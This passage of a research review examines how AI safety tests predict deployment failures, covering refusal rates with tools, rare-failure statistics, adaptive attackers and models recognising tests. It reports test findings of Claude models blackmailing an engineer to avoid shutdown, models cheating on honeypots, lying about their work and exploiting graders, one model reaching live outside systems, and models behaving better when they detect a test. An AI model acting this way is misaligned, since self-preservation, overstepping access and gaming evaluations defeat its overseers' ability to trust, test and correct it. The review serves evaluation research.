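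Pan and colleagues traced much of the weakening to the structured format, with labelled fields, that developers usually use to describe tools to a model. When they rewrote the same descriptions as plain text, the separation in Llama rose from 0.74 to 0.89. When they kept the format but replaced the words with nonsense, the separation was only 0.78. They suggest that training has taught models to treat the format as a cue to act.

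To test whether the structured tool format made Llama refuse less often, the researchers partly cancelled the format's effect on the model's activations. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 5% to 47.5%, but 7.5% of outputs became unusable. Doubling the correction made 77.5% of outputs unusable. A less disruptive remedy is to have the model judge each request using plain-text tool descriptions before it acts. This raised the average refusal rate of four models on AgentHarm from 24% to 71%, compared with 45% when the judging step used the structured format. The extra step also changed how the models ranked, with GPT-5.4-mini going from the second-highest refusal rate to the lowest. A company should therefore compare complete systems, including their safeguards.

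Takehi and colleagues propose that a harmful request gets buried as tool results accumulate. Failures became more common as the number of tool calls rose, but a model that is going to refuse has little use for more calls, so whether it refuses may explain how many calls it makes. Stronger evidence is that repeating the original request just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average. What the tools returned seems to matter less, since models failed to refuse about 34% of requests whether the zoom tool worked or just returned the original picture.

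### Safety training that covers only conversations

One possible cause of the gap is that developers taught models to refuse in conversations but gave them too little practice with tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reaches this conclusion about Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Nearly all the safety training for those models consisted of conversations without tools, which had been enough when people mainly used models for chat. But in fictional agent tasks, the models sometimes did serious harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of runs, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

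Kutasov and colleagues tested the explanation by adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety conversations. The tools were never useful for the task, yet behaviour in the agent scenarios improved faster during training. This fits the finding that visible tools alone can lower refusals. However, the researchers changed the tool descriptions and system prompts together, so the result doesn't show how much the tool descriptions contributed.

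Other results show that training without tools can carry over to acting with them. Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on conversations in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas and the model explained its reasoning. The rate of harmful behavior in the agent scenarios fell to around 1% or less. About ten times as much training on scenarios that closely resembled the test lowered the rate only from 22% to 15% when the examples simply showed the model behaving well, and to about 3% when they also included the reasons for doing so.

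The quality of the advice also mattered. The rate was 19% without a step in which Claude rewrote the replies to fit Anthropic's principles. Nawal and colleagues also trained small models to refuse in plain text. Harmful tool calls fell in all three cases where the model would still use tools for harmless requests, though some harmful calls remained. Training a model to be safe in conversation can therefore make it safer when it acts, but its refusal rate doesn't show whether this has happened.

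The researchers wrote the scenarios to elicit blackmail, so the 22% does not forecast how often Sonnet 4 would blackmail anyone in deployment. A rate near zero on these scenarios would not be enough to establish safety elsewhere either. Anthropic's alignment blog later described a broader search of simulated deployments that still found worrying behaviour by agents.

Training on scenarios like those in a test can also hide a gap between models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive that training, scored zero on the same kind of test. But in situations far from the training scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

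## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A test can contain the right kinds of task and still be too short to catch a rare failure. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test runs without deleting a file it should have kept. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p = 0.3%. So rates up to about 0.3% remain plausible, and at that rate the agent would wrongly delete files in about 30,000 of 10 million uses.

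If a test of n runs produces no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the failure rate. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies apply it to side effects that never appeared in their trials. Regulators tell the companies to use the rule even after patients start reporting the side effect, instead of calculating a frequency from those voluntary reports.

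The upper limit is too low if the runs are not independent. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, gives a rough correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of similar runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group. If the 1,000 runs are 40 scenarios repeated 25 times each, and ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 294 independent runs. The upper limit then rises to about 1%, or 100,000 failures in 10 million uses.

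The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a run. Anthropic tested its older model Claude 2 on 328 harmful prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts (1.2%) had produced at least one harmful response. But Kaur points out that users receive individual responses, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The share could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, to 1.2%, if each produced five.

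### Why two clean records can't be ranked

Two models can both finish 1,000 runs without a failure even if one fails once in 2,000 runs on average and the other once in a million. The observed failure ratio is 0/0, so we can't use the test to forecast which model will fail more often or by what factor.

A clean record is more useful when the other model did fail. The ratio is then infinite, but *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* points out that the result can still be clear evidence of a difference between the models. If two models have equal failure rates and equal numbers of runs, each failure is equally likely to come from either. The chance that six failures all come from the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. A six-to-zero split therefore supports a rank forecast at the usual 5% standard, while a five-to-zero split, at about 6%, just misses it.

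The company can work out in advance how many runs it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between failure rates a and b at that standard, the usual approximation is

runs per model = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)².

| Failure rate of the worse model | Runs per model if the better one fails half as often | Runs per model if it fails a fifth as often |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,670 | 1,460 |
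| 0.1% | 47,000 | 14,700 |
| 0.01% | 471,000 | 147,000 |

Each time failures become ten times rarer, the test has to be ten times longer. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. They wanted to know whether the training had made unsafe comparisons rarer. In 2,000 runs per model, they typically saw no failures from either version. They needed a few hundred thousand runs in total to show that the trained copy failed less often.

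### How much a clean record should change a forecast

A clean record can still make a low failure rate more believable. Suppose a model fails either at an unacceptable rate u or at an acceptable rate s. Kaur divides the chance of a clean record under the first rate by its chance under the second:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − u) / (1 − s)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds that the model is unacceptable by this ratio gives the new odds. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. After 520 clean runs, if u is 1% and s is 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and a company that started at 50% should lower its probability that the model is unacceptable to 7%. If u is 0.1% and s is 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. Cutting the odds to a tenth would take 458 clean runs in the first case and 4,602 in the second.

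A test that provokes failures more selectively needs fewer runs. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unacceptable to a ninth of what they were. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts at the lower pair of rates. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would cut the odds only to two thirds. A failed campaign is therefore not necessarily reassuring, even if the attackers usually succeed against unacceptable models.

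### One answer per query hides rare failures

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer in the test may get a harmful one later. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. They first took one answer to each, always choosing the model's most likely next word, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

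| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to the same share of requests when each request got one answer. With repeated answers, Llama had given harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen up to about 1,000 answers per request, and to more after that. By 10,000 answers, the gap was 10 points. The other models kept the same rank, so the short test predicted rank better than it predicted how often a persistent user would get a harmful answer.

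Some of the answers marked harmful may have been safe. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. For Olmo, only 17.9% of requests had a flagged answer, so the grader probably made this mistake at most about once in 50,000 of Olmo's answers, but it may have erred more often on other models.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest wording. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a very poor forecast for a user who words the same request differently.

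To avoid sampling 10,000 answers for every query, the researchers used importance sampling, which means they sampled from an altered model that fails more often and then corrected for the alteration. They made the altered model by shifting the original model's internal activations. Suppose the altered model fails in 100 of 500 samples, and each of those failing answers is 2,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original. Each failure then counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the original model's estimated failure rate is 100 / 2,000 / 500, or 0.01%. The study's estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

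Reichherzer and colleagues made failures more common by reversing, and then exaggerating, the change that safety training had made to the model's word probabilities. With about 1,000 marked runs per estimate, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling, for rates down to about 1 in 100,000. That is accurate enough for many rate forecasts but may not be for a ratio forecast, because if two estimates are each off by a factor of three, their ratio can be off by a factor of nine. Both methods also require access to the model's internals or its full word probabilities, which a company buying a closed model usually lacks.

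### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Importance sampling measures the risk of queries that the tester already has. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, tried to forecast the risk of the worst query among many more that nobody has tested. Their method starts from each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. With natural logarithms throughout, it works like this:

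1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Higher probabilities give higher scores: 1% becomes −1.5, and 37% becomes 0.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Treat the highest as one that a share 1/(m + 1) of all queries would reach, the second as one that 2/(m + 1) would reach, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
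5. Extend the line to the score Q that one query in n would reach, where n is the number of queries in deployment.

For the last step, set the share to 1/n and solve for Q:

ln(1/n) = aQ + b
−ln n = aQ + b
Q = −(ln n + b) / a

The forecast probability for the worst query is then exp(−exp(−Q)). The last line of the derivation in the published paper has ln n − b, which does not follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with a plus sign instead.

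Here are the forecasts for two invented models. Model J has a = −4.61 and b = −13.8, and model K has a = −9.21 and b = −18.4:

| Number of queries | J: score | J: worst query | K: score | K: worst query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | −1.50 | 1.1% | −1.25 | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | −1.00 | 6.6% | −1.00 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.50 | 19% | −0.75 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 37% | −0.50 | 19% |

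K looks worse in the test, but J's worst query is more dangerous than K's once there are more than 10,000 queries. A buyer who compared only the worst test results would choose J, the wrong model for a large deployment. With the sign of b as printed, J's forecast for 1,000 queries would be 99% instead of 1.1%.

The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that the highest values from many distributions behave in one of three ways. In one, the Gumbel case, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues argue informally for expecting this case and then check whether the forecasts work.

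For their main experiment, they had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a model answers it with one specific harmful answer, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query is answered once. This chance can be high even if every query is very unlikely to get a harmful answer, because small risks add up over many queries, as they do over the steps of a long task.

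The baseline for comparison fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error of each method in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
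| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts as that 72% figure, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A company could use such a forecast as a warning, but using it as a limit would be risky because the line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The baseline's were too low 72% of the time.

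In a second experiment, models with 100,000 different system prompts answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was misaligned, such as seeking power. The method's forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. The method had a smaller advantage on questions where no test prompt had made the model favour the misaligned option, which are the ones that need a forecast. On those, the error was 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline.

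Jones and colleagues also tested something close to a rank forecast. They predicted which of two models would write the more dangerous query on a fixed budget, given that one was cheaper and could write more queries. The forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. Large gaps in the tail were easier to rank, as they are in ordinary tests, and the forecast was right 79% of the time when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100.

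### When deployment contains queries the test lacked

The method's central assumption is that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by randomly dividing one pool of queries. Their results are evidence about forecasting from a small number of queries to a large one, and they acknowledge that they did not study a change in the kind of query. For a similar forecast, Angell and colleagues also divided their reworded requests at random, so different wordings of the same request could fall on both sides of the split.

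A company's test queries rarely come from the same distribution as its users' queries. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real conversations. On a scale where identical texts score 1, prompts within the test sets had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.06 to real prompts. A difference is expected because most real users are not trying to cause harm, and the comparison does not show how closely the tests resemble real attacks. Attackers who adapt to a model would also move away from any fixed set of queries.

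Even random sampling from the right distribution can leave out the queries that matter. Schwarzer and Niekum showed this with a game in which the system prompt gives a model a secret password that it must never reveal. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a program had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts has roughly an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts will usually contain some. When the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts.

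They then put only prompts from the mildest family in the test and only prompts from the other four in the deployment set. The forecast of the worst prompt was too low in 67 of 70 cases. The average squared error, in squared orders of magnitude, rose from 3.1 with random division to 13.8, which means a typical miss grew from a factor of about 60 to about 5,000. A forecast can therefore be too low almost every time when the test leaves out the most dangerous kind of query. The 67 of 70 figure is not an estimate of how often a company's forecasts would be too low, because the experiment put all the strongest attacks in deployment.

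Forecasts were also inaccurate for prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, that its moderation data marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecasts were too low for all eleven models, by factors of 5 to 246 at the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst. Here the test and deployment prompts came from the same collection. But 44 prompts is a very small test, and picking each model's worst size makes the results look worse than a typical forecast.

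The error can go in either direction. With larger samples and other measures of risk on WildChat, most forecasts were too high on average. Some scores have a natural maximum, and a straight line continues past it. Multiplying every forecast by the same safety margin therefore can't fix the method.

Checking whether the curve fits may not help either. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index, a number that describes how slowly extreme values become rarer, for the toxicity of one model's replies with and without noise in its inputs. With 2,000 prompts, the two estimates differed by 0.28, nearly three times the smallest difference Zhou had decided in advance to take seriously. With 30,000 prompts, they differed by 0.009. Nearly all of the apparent gap in the smaller samples was sampling error, even though those samples had passed a standard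 check of fit. Jones and colleagues avoid estimating this index by assuming the shape of the tail, but it is hard to tell from a line through ten points when that assumption is wrong.

### Training a model to fail predictably

A better forecasting formula won't help if the highest test scores contain no information about a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead. At each training step, they randomly divided a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error.

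A model could also become more predictable by becoming worse. In an early version of the password game, training cut the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk.

With this block in place and a new random division at every step, training reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to leak less reduced the error by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, the two kinds of training did about equally well, with factors of 14 and 15, so training for predictability is not always better than ordinary safety training.

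The method also worked when the test contained only the mildest family of prompts, reducing the error by a factor of 59. But the training had used the same split between prompt families, so the developers already had samples of what deployment would contain. A company could not train this way for an unknown kind of query.

The first attempts on the toxic WildChat prompts improved the forecasts, but the models stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks. A gentler version kept nearly all replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. All the trained language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and a buyer can't retrain a closed model.

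Training against a score can also teach a model to fail in a way that the score misses. The password score covers only the first word of a reply, so a model could improve its score by leaking the password later. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies. The version trained for predictability and the version trained only to leak less never leaked it. By the rule of three, either could still leak in up to 0.04% of replies, or more if repeated answers to the same prompt tend to fail together. Both kinds of training prevented most leaks on these prompts, but the check can't show which of the two models leaks less.

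## Attackers who adapt and models that recognise tests

Attackers change the mix of cases that a system meets in deployment, because they look for inputs that make it fail and switch methods when a weakness is fixed. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a separate problem because the model may answer the same request differently in a test than it would for a real user.

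### Average failures and worst cases

Suppose testers try five kinds of attack on two systems, L and M. Each attack tries to make an agent send customer records to an outsider, and the table shows how often it succeeds:

| Attack | L | M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 12% |
| 2 | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 0% | 14% |
| 4 | 0% | 11% |
| 5 | 40% | 13% |
| Average | 8% | 12% |
| Highest | 40% | 14% |

A fixed test that uses each attack equally often ranks system L as safer than system M. But an attacker who knows the best attack on each system succeeds in 40% of attempts against L and 14% against M.

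Repeated attempts alone would not reverse the ranking. An attacker who makes 20 attempts, choosing an attack at random each time, has an 81% chance of at least one success against L and 92% against M. An attacker who has learned which attack works best has a 92% chance against L in only five attempts, compared with 53% against M. With enough attempts, this attacker will almost certainly get through both systems, so the choice between them hardly matters.

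Reweighting can't solve this, because L and M need different weights. All of L's weight belongs on attack 5. If the developer blocks that attack, the weight moves to whatever works next, which the test may not have included. Apart from sampling error, the highest success rate in a fixed test is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Extrapolating from the riskiest test queries doesn't help either, because it assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution.

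*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. If two defences had original rates of 1% and 4%, and adaptive attackers succeed against both more than 90% of the time, the fourfold gap almost disappears. The results don't show whether the original ranking survived, because the tests differed between defences.

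The average is still the right measure for failures that nobody is trying to cause. The worst case matters more when one successful attack does most of the damage, as with a stolen database. A company could compare two systems under attack by giving equally skilled attackers the same amount of time against each. The ranking would apply to attackers with about that much skill and time.

### How well models recognise tests

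Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognises tests. They compared its runs on six groups of conventional tests with real ChatGPT conversations. A separate copy of the model read each record and judged whether it came from a test. Two other monitors searched GPT-5.2's own reasoning, one for statements that it was in an alignment test (which checks for behaviour such as scheming or reward hacking) and the other for any reasoning about how people were overseeing it.

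| Share of runs | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the run a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning considers the oversight process | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector seemed to rely mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came largely from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer real conversations again, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

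Williams and colleagues asked the detector directly, so its labels show that the tests are easy to recognise, but not that GPT-5.2 was thinking about being tested during nearly every one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats such results as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so otherwise.

The earlier *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 records from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the best model scored 0.83 overall at recognising tests and 0.95 on agent tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Li and colleagues' own newer collection, 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. But the scores depended on which model had written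 the replies in the real conversations, and this could change the ranking, so small differences in recognition between models mean little.

Models can differ widely in how often they recognise tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that GPT-6 Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for its predecessor, according to 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026). The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 recognised a test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases, GLM 5.1 in 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 17%. The testers attributed DeepSeek's low figure to weaker reasoning. Differences between these models' scores on that test would partly reflect how well each model recognised it.

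### Correcting for recognition

If testers know how recognition affects a model's failures, they can correct for it. Suppose a model fails in 0.5% of the runs it takes for tests and 5.5% of the runs it doesn't. If r is the share it takes for tests, its overall failure rate is

r × 0.5% + (1 − r) × 5.5%.

Suppose a model fails in 0.5% of the runs it believes are tests and 5.5% of the rest. If it recognises 90% of test runs as tests, its failure rate in testing is 0.45% + 0.55% = 1%. If it mistakes 5% of deployment runs for tests, its failure rate in deployment is 0.025% + 5.225% = 5.25%. A company that relied on the test result would see more than five times as many failures as it expected.

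Test recognition can also create a gap in test results between models that would fail equally often in deployment. Suppose a second model has the same two failure rates as the first but recognises only 20% of the test runs. It fails 4.5% of the test runs, which is 4.5 times the first model's rate. If both models mistake 5% of real runs for tests, both will fail 5.25% of the time in deployment, so even a forecast that only ranks the second model as worse would be wrong.

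The correction reweights two kinds of run, those the model recognised as tests and those it did not. Like any reweighting, it assumes that the tester can tell the two kinds apart, that the test contains enough unrecognised runs, and that each kind fails at the same rate in deployment as in the test.

Testers often count a run as recognised only if the model's reasoning mentions a test. In 10,000 test runs, the first model would recognise 9,000 as tests and fail 45 of those, and it would fail 55 of the 1,000 it did not recognise. Suppose it mentions its suspicion in a random third of the recognised runs. The tester would then count 7,000 runs as unrecognised, with 85 failures, a rate of 1.2%. The corrected forecast for deployment would also be about 1.2%, far below the true rate of 5.25%.

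Models' statements seem to be a poor guide to whether they recognise a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared six open models' statements with a probe of their internal activations. At its best layer in each model, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of suspicion, and the correlation between the probe and the statements never exceeded 0.19. For four of the models, it was no higher than for a random direction in the activations. Heidari and colleagues also cite an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model voiced suspicion so often. A model that rarely voices suspicion may be no easier to assess, because it may still recognise the test.

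A model may still behave differently in tests after mentions of being tested are removed from its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in deployment. They then resampled one model's reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and in a smaller model the remaining gap was 65 points. Because they trained this difference into the models, the study doesn't show how often it arises without such training.

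The correction can also fail when too few runs go unrecognised. If a model recognised 98.9% of a 1,000-run test, the lowest share the detector recognised, only 11 runs would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. At a true failure rate of 5.5%, there would be a 54% chance of seeing no failures in those 11 runs, and seeing none would leave rates up to about 24% plausible. If the model recognised every run, the test would provide no information about its behaviour in unrecognised ones.

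Even with enough runs, the two groups may differ in other ways. A model may recognise crude temptations as tests but miss subtle ones that would fool it anyway. The 5.5% would then partly reflect how subtle the scenarios were and would be too high for ordinary work. A model also may not behave well when it mistakes real work for a test. 新智元 describes an Anthropic review of more than 140,000 cybersecurity test runs, which found three in which Claude reached the real internet and accessed organisations' live systems, believing that everything it met was part of the simulation.

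Developers' reports may not give enough information for the correction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's readings of the model's internal state indicated that it had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. But cheema finds little or no estimate of how the choices changed, so a reader can't tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse.

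### Changing what the model believes

To separate the effect of recognition from the effect of the scenario, researchers have to keep the task the same and change only the model's belief. The simplest way is to tell the model. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the author used a honeypot, a test with a planted opportunity to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The table shows the cheating rates:

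| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Failure ratio | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The line hardly affected Fable 5.1, but it cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four fifths. A company's own tasks don't include such a line, so the ratio of 1.7 is a better basis for a forecast. Even that ratio could be too high if Fable 5.2 recognised some of the honeypots without being told. The experiment used only one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

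On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But peralice's impression was that they lied about their work and exploited weak graders about equally often. If so, the threefold gap may largely reflect how well Fable 5.2 avoids obvious traps. On Gray Swan's scenarios, the two models cheated equally often.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) also found causal evidence that being aware of a test makes models less likely to act covertly, and that being unaware of it makes them more likely to. Covert actions include hiding relevant information from the people in charge.

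Other researchers change the belief by shifting the model's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with tests. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that making Qwen3 less aware of tests doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks. But making models more aware increased harmful behaviour on hypothetical tasks, and the effect on tasks with real data varied between models. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a similar experiment by Anthropic, in which suppressing the model's internal recognition of tests made it more likely to help with misuse.

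These interventions may change behaviour directly as well as through the model's belief. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues looked for such side effects in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). They identified the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most when a model's reasoning mentioned a test, and held each at its usual level. Across four models or training stages, the share of runs that mentioned a test fell from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%.

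One of the models, QwQ-32B, also refused less often, even in runs with no mention of a test. The loss of these mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. Some of the neurons directly made the model more likely to refuse. When Feng and colleagues preserved that effect, about half of the lost refusals returned, while mentions of tests stayed rare. The other half of the drop might involve unspoken recognition of tests or another side effect.

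This affects the recognition correction. Suppose a tester estimates the 5.5% failure rate for unrecognised runs by suppressing recognition in this way, and half of the rise from 0.5% is a side effect of the suppression. The true rate in unrecognised runs would be 3%, and the deployment forecast should be 2.9% instead of 5.25%.

### What the model thinks the test is for

The correction assumes that all runs in which the model recognises a test are alike, but a model may respond differently to a test of its skill than to a test of its safety. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when its reasoning treated it as a user's attempt to test its limits.

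The effects of believing that a test measures safety and believing that it measures skill can cancel out. Suppose a model fails in 4% of runs it doesn't recognise as tests, 1% of runs it believes are safety tests and 7% of runs it believes are skill tests. If the two beliefs are equally common, the model also fails in 4% of the runs it recognises as tests, so recognition seems to make no difference. The failure rate could then be 1% on a new test with a more obvious safety purpose, even though the model hadn't changed.

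Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found evidence of this in OpenAI's agents. They compared long test tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle with similar situations in real use. All six models behaved safely less often in the tests than in deployment. The gaps were largest for the models that most often wrongly stated what the test was measuring.

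Hsu and Arnesen then changed the instructions. Telling agents that they were in a test had no significant effect, but describing what the test measured changed their success rates substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rates in opposite directions. A tester who assumed that recognition always makes models look safer would have corrected these results in the wrong direction. Testers therefore need to record both whether the model recognises a test and what it thinks the test is for.

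### When recognition makes little difference

Some researchers, including Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026), reply that recognising a test usually has little effect on what models do. Fable 5.1's results support this view, as do those of Hsu and Arnesen's agents when told only that they were in a test. Feng and colleagues could trace only a small share of the fall in refusals to the model's statements, which also supports it. If this view is right for a given model, a test that the model always recognises can still give a good forecast, provided that the tasks resemble those in deployment.

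But telling a model that it is being tested is a weak experiment if the model usually recognises tests anyway. In the worked example, the model already recognises 90% of test runs. Telling it in every run would raise that to 100% and lower its failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A tester would need about 4,670 runs with the announcement and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. A smaller experiment would probably find no significant effect, even though the model fails 11 times as often when it doesn't recognise a test.

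A better experiment makes the test harder to recognise. 新智元 reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed awareness of being tested in 77% to 95% of runs on tests with an obvious safety conflict, and in 25% to 67% when the testers presented the tasks as ordinary engineering or research. A failure rate that stays the same after such a change is good evidence that recognition matters little for that model and kind of failure. If the rate rises, the tester has to check that the disguise didn't also make the task harder or the right action less clear.

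The reply may also become less accurate as models change, because an estimate of how recognition affects one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Fable 5.2 responded strongly to a line that hardly affected its immediate predecessor. Bharadwaj summarises work by the research company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this makes them look safer than they are. Feng and colleagues found that the open model OLMo 3 mentioned tests much more often after its last stage of training, which rewards answers that a program can check, than after the two stages before it.

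### Deliberate underperformance

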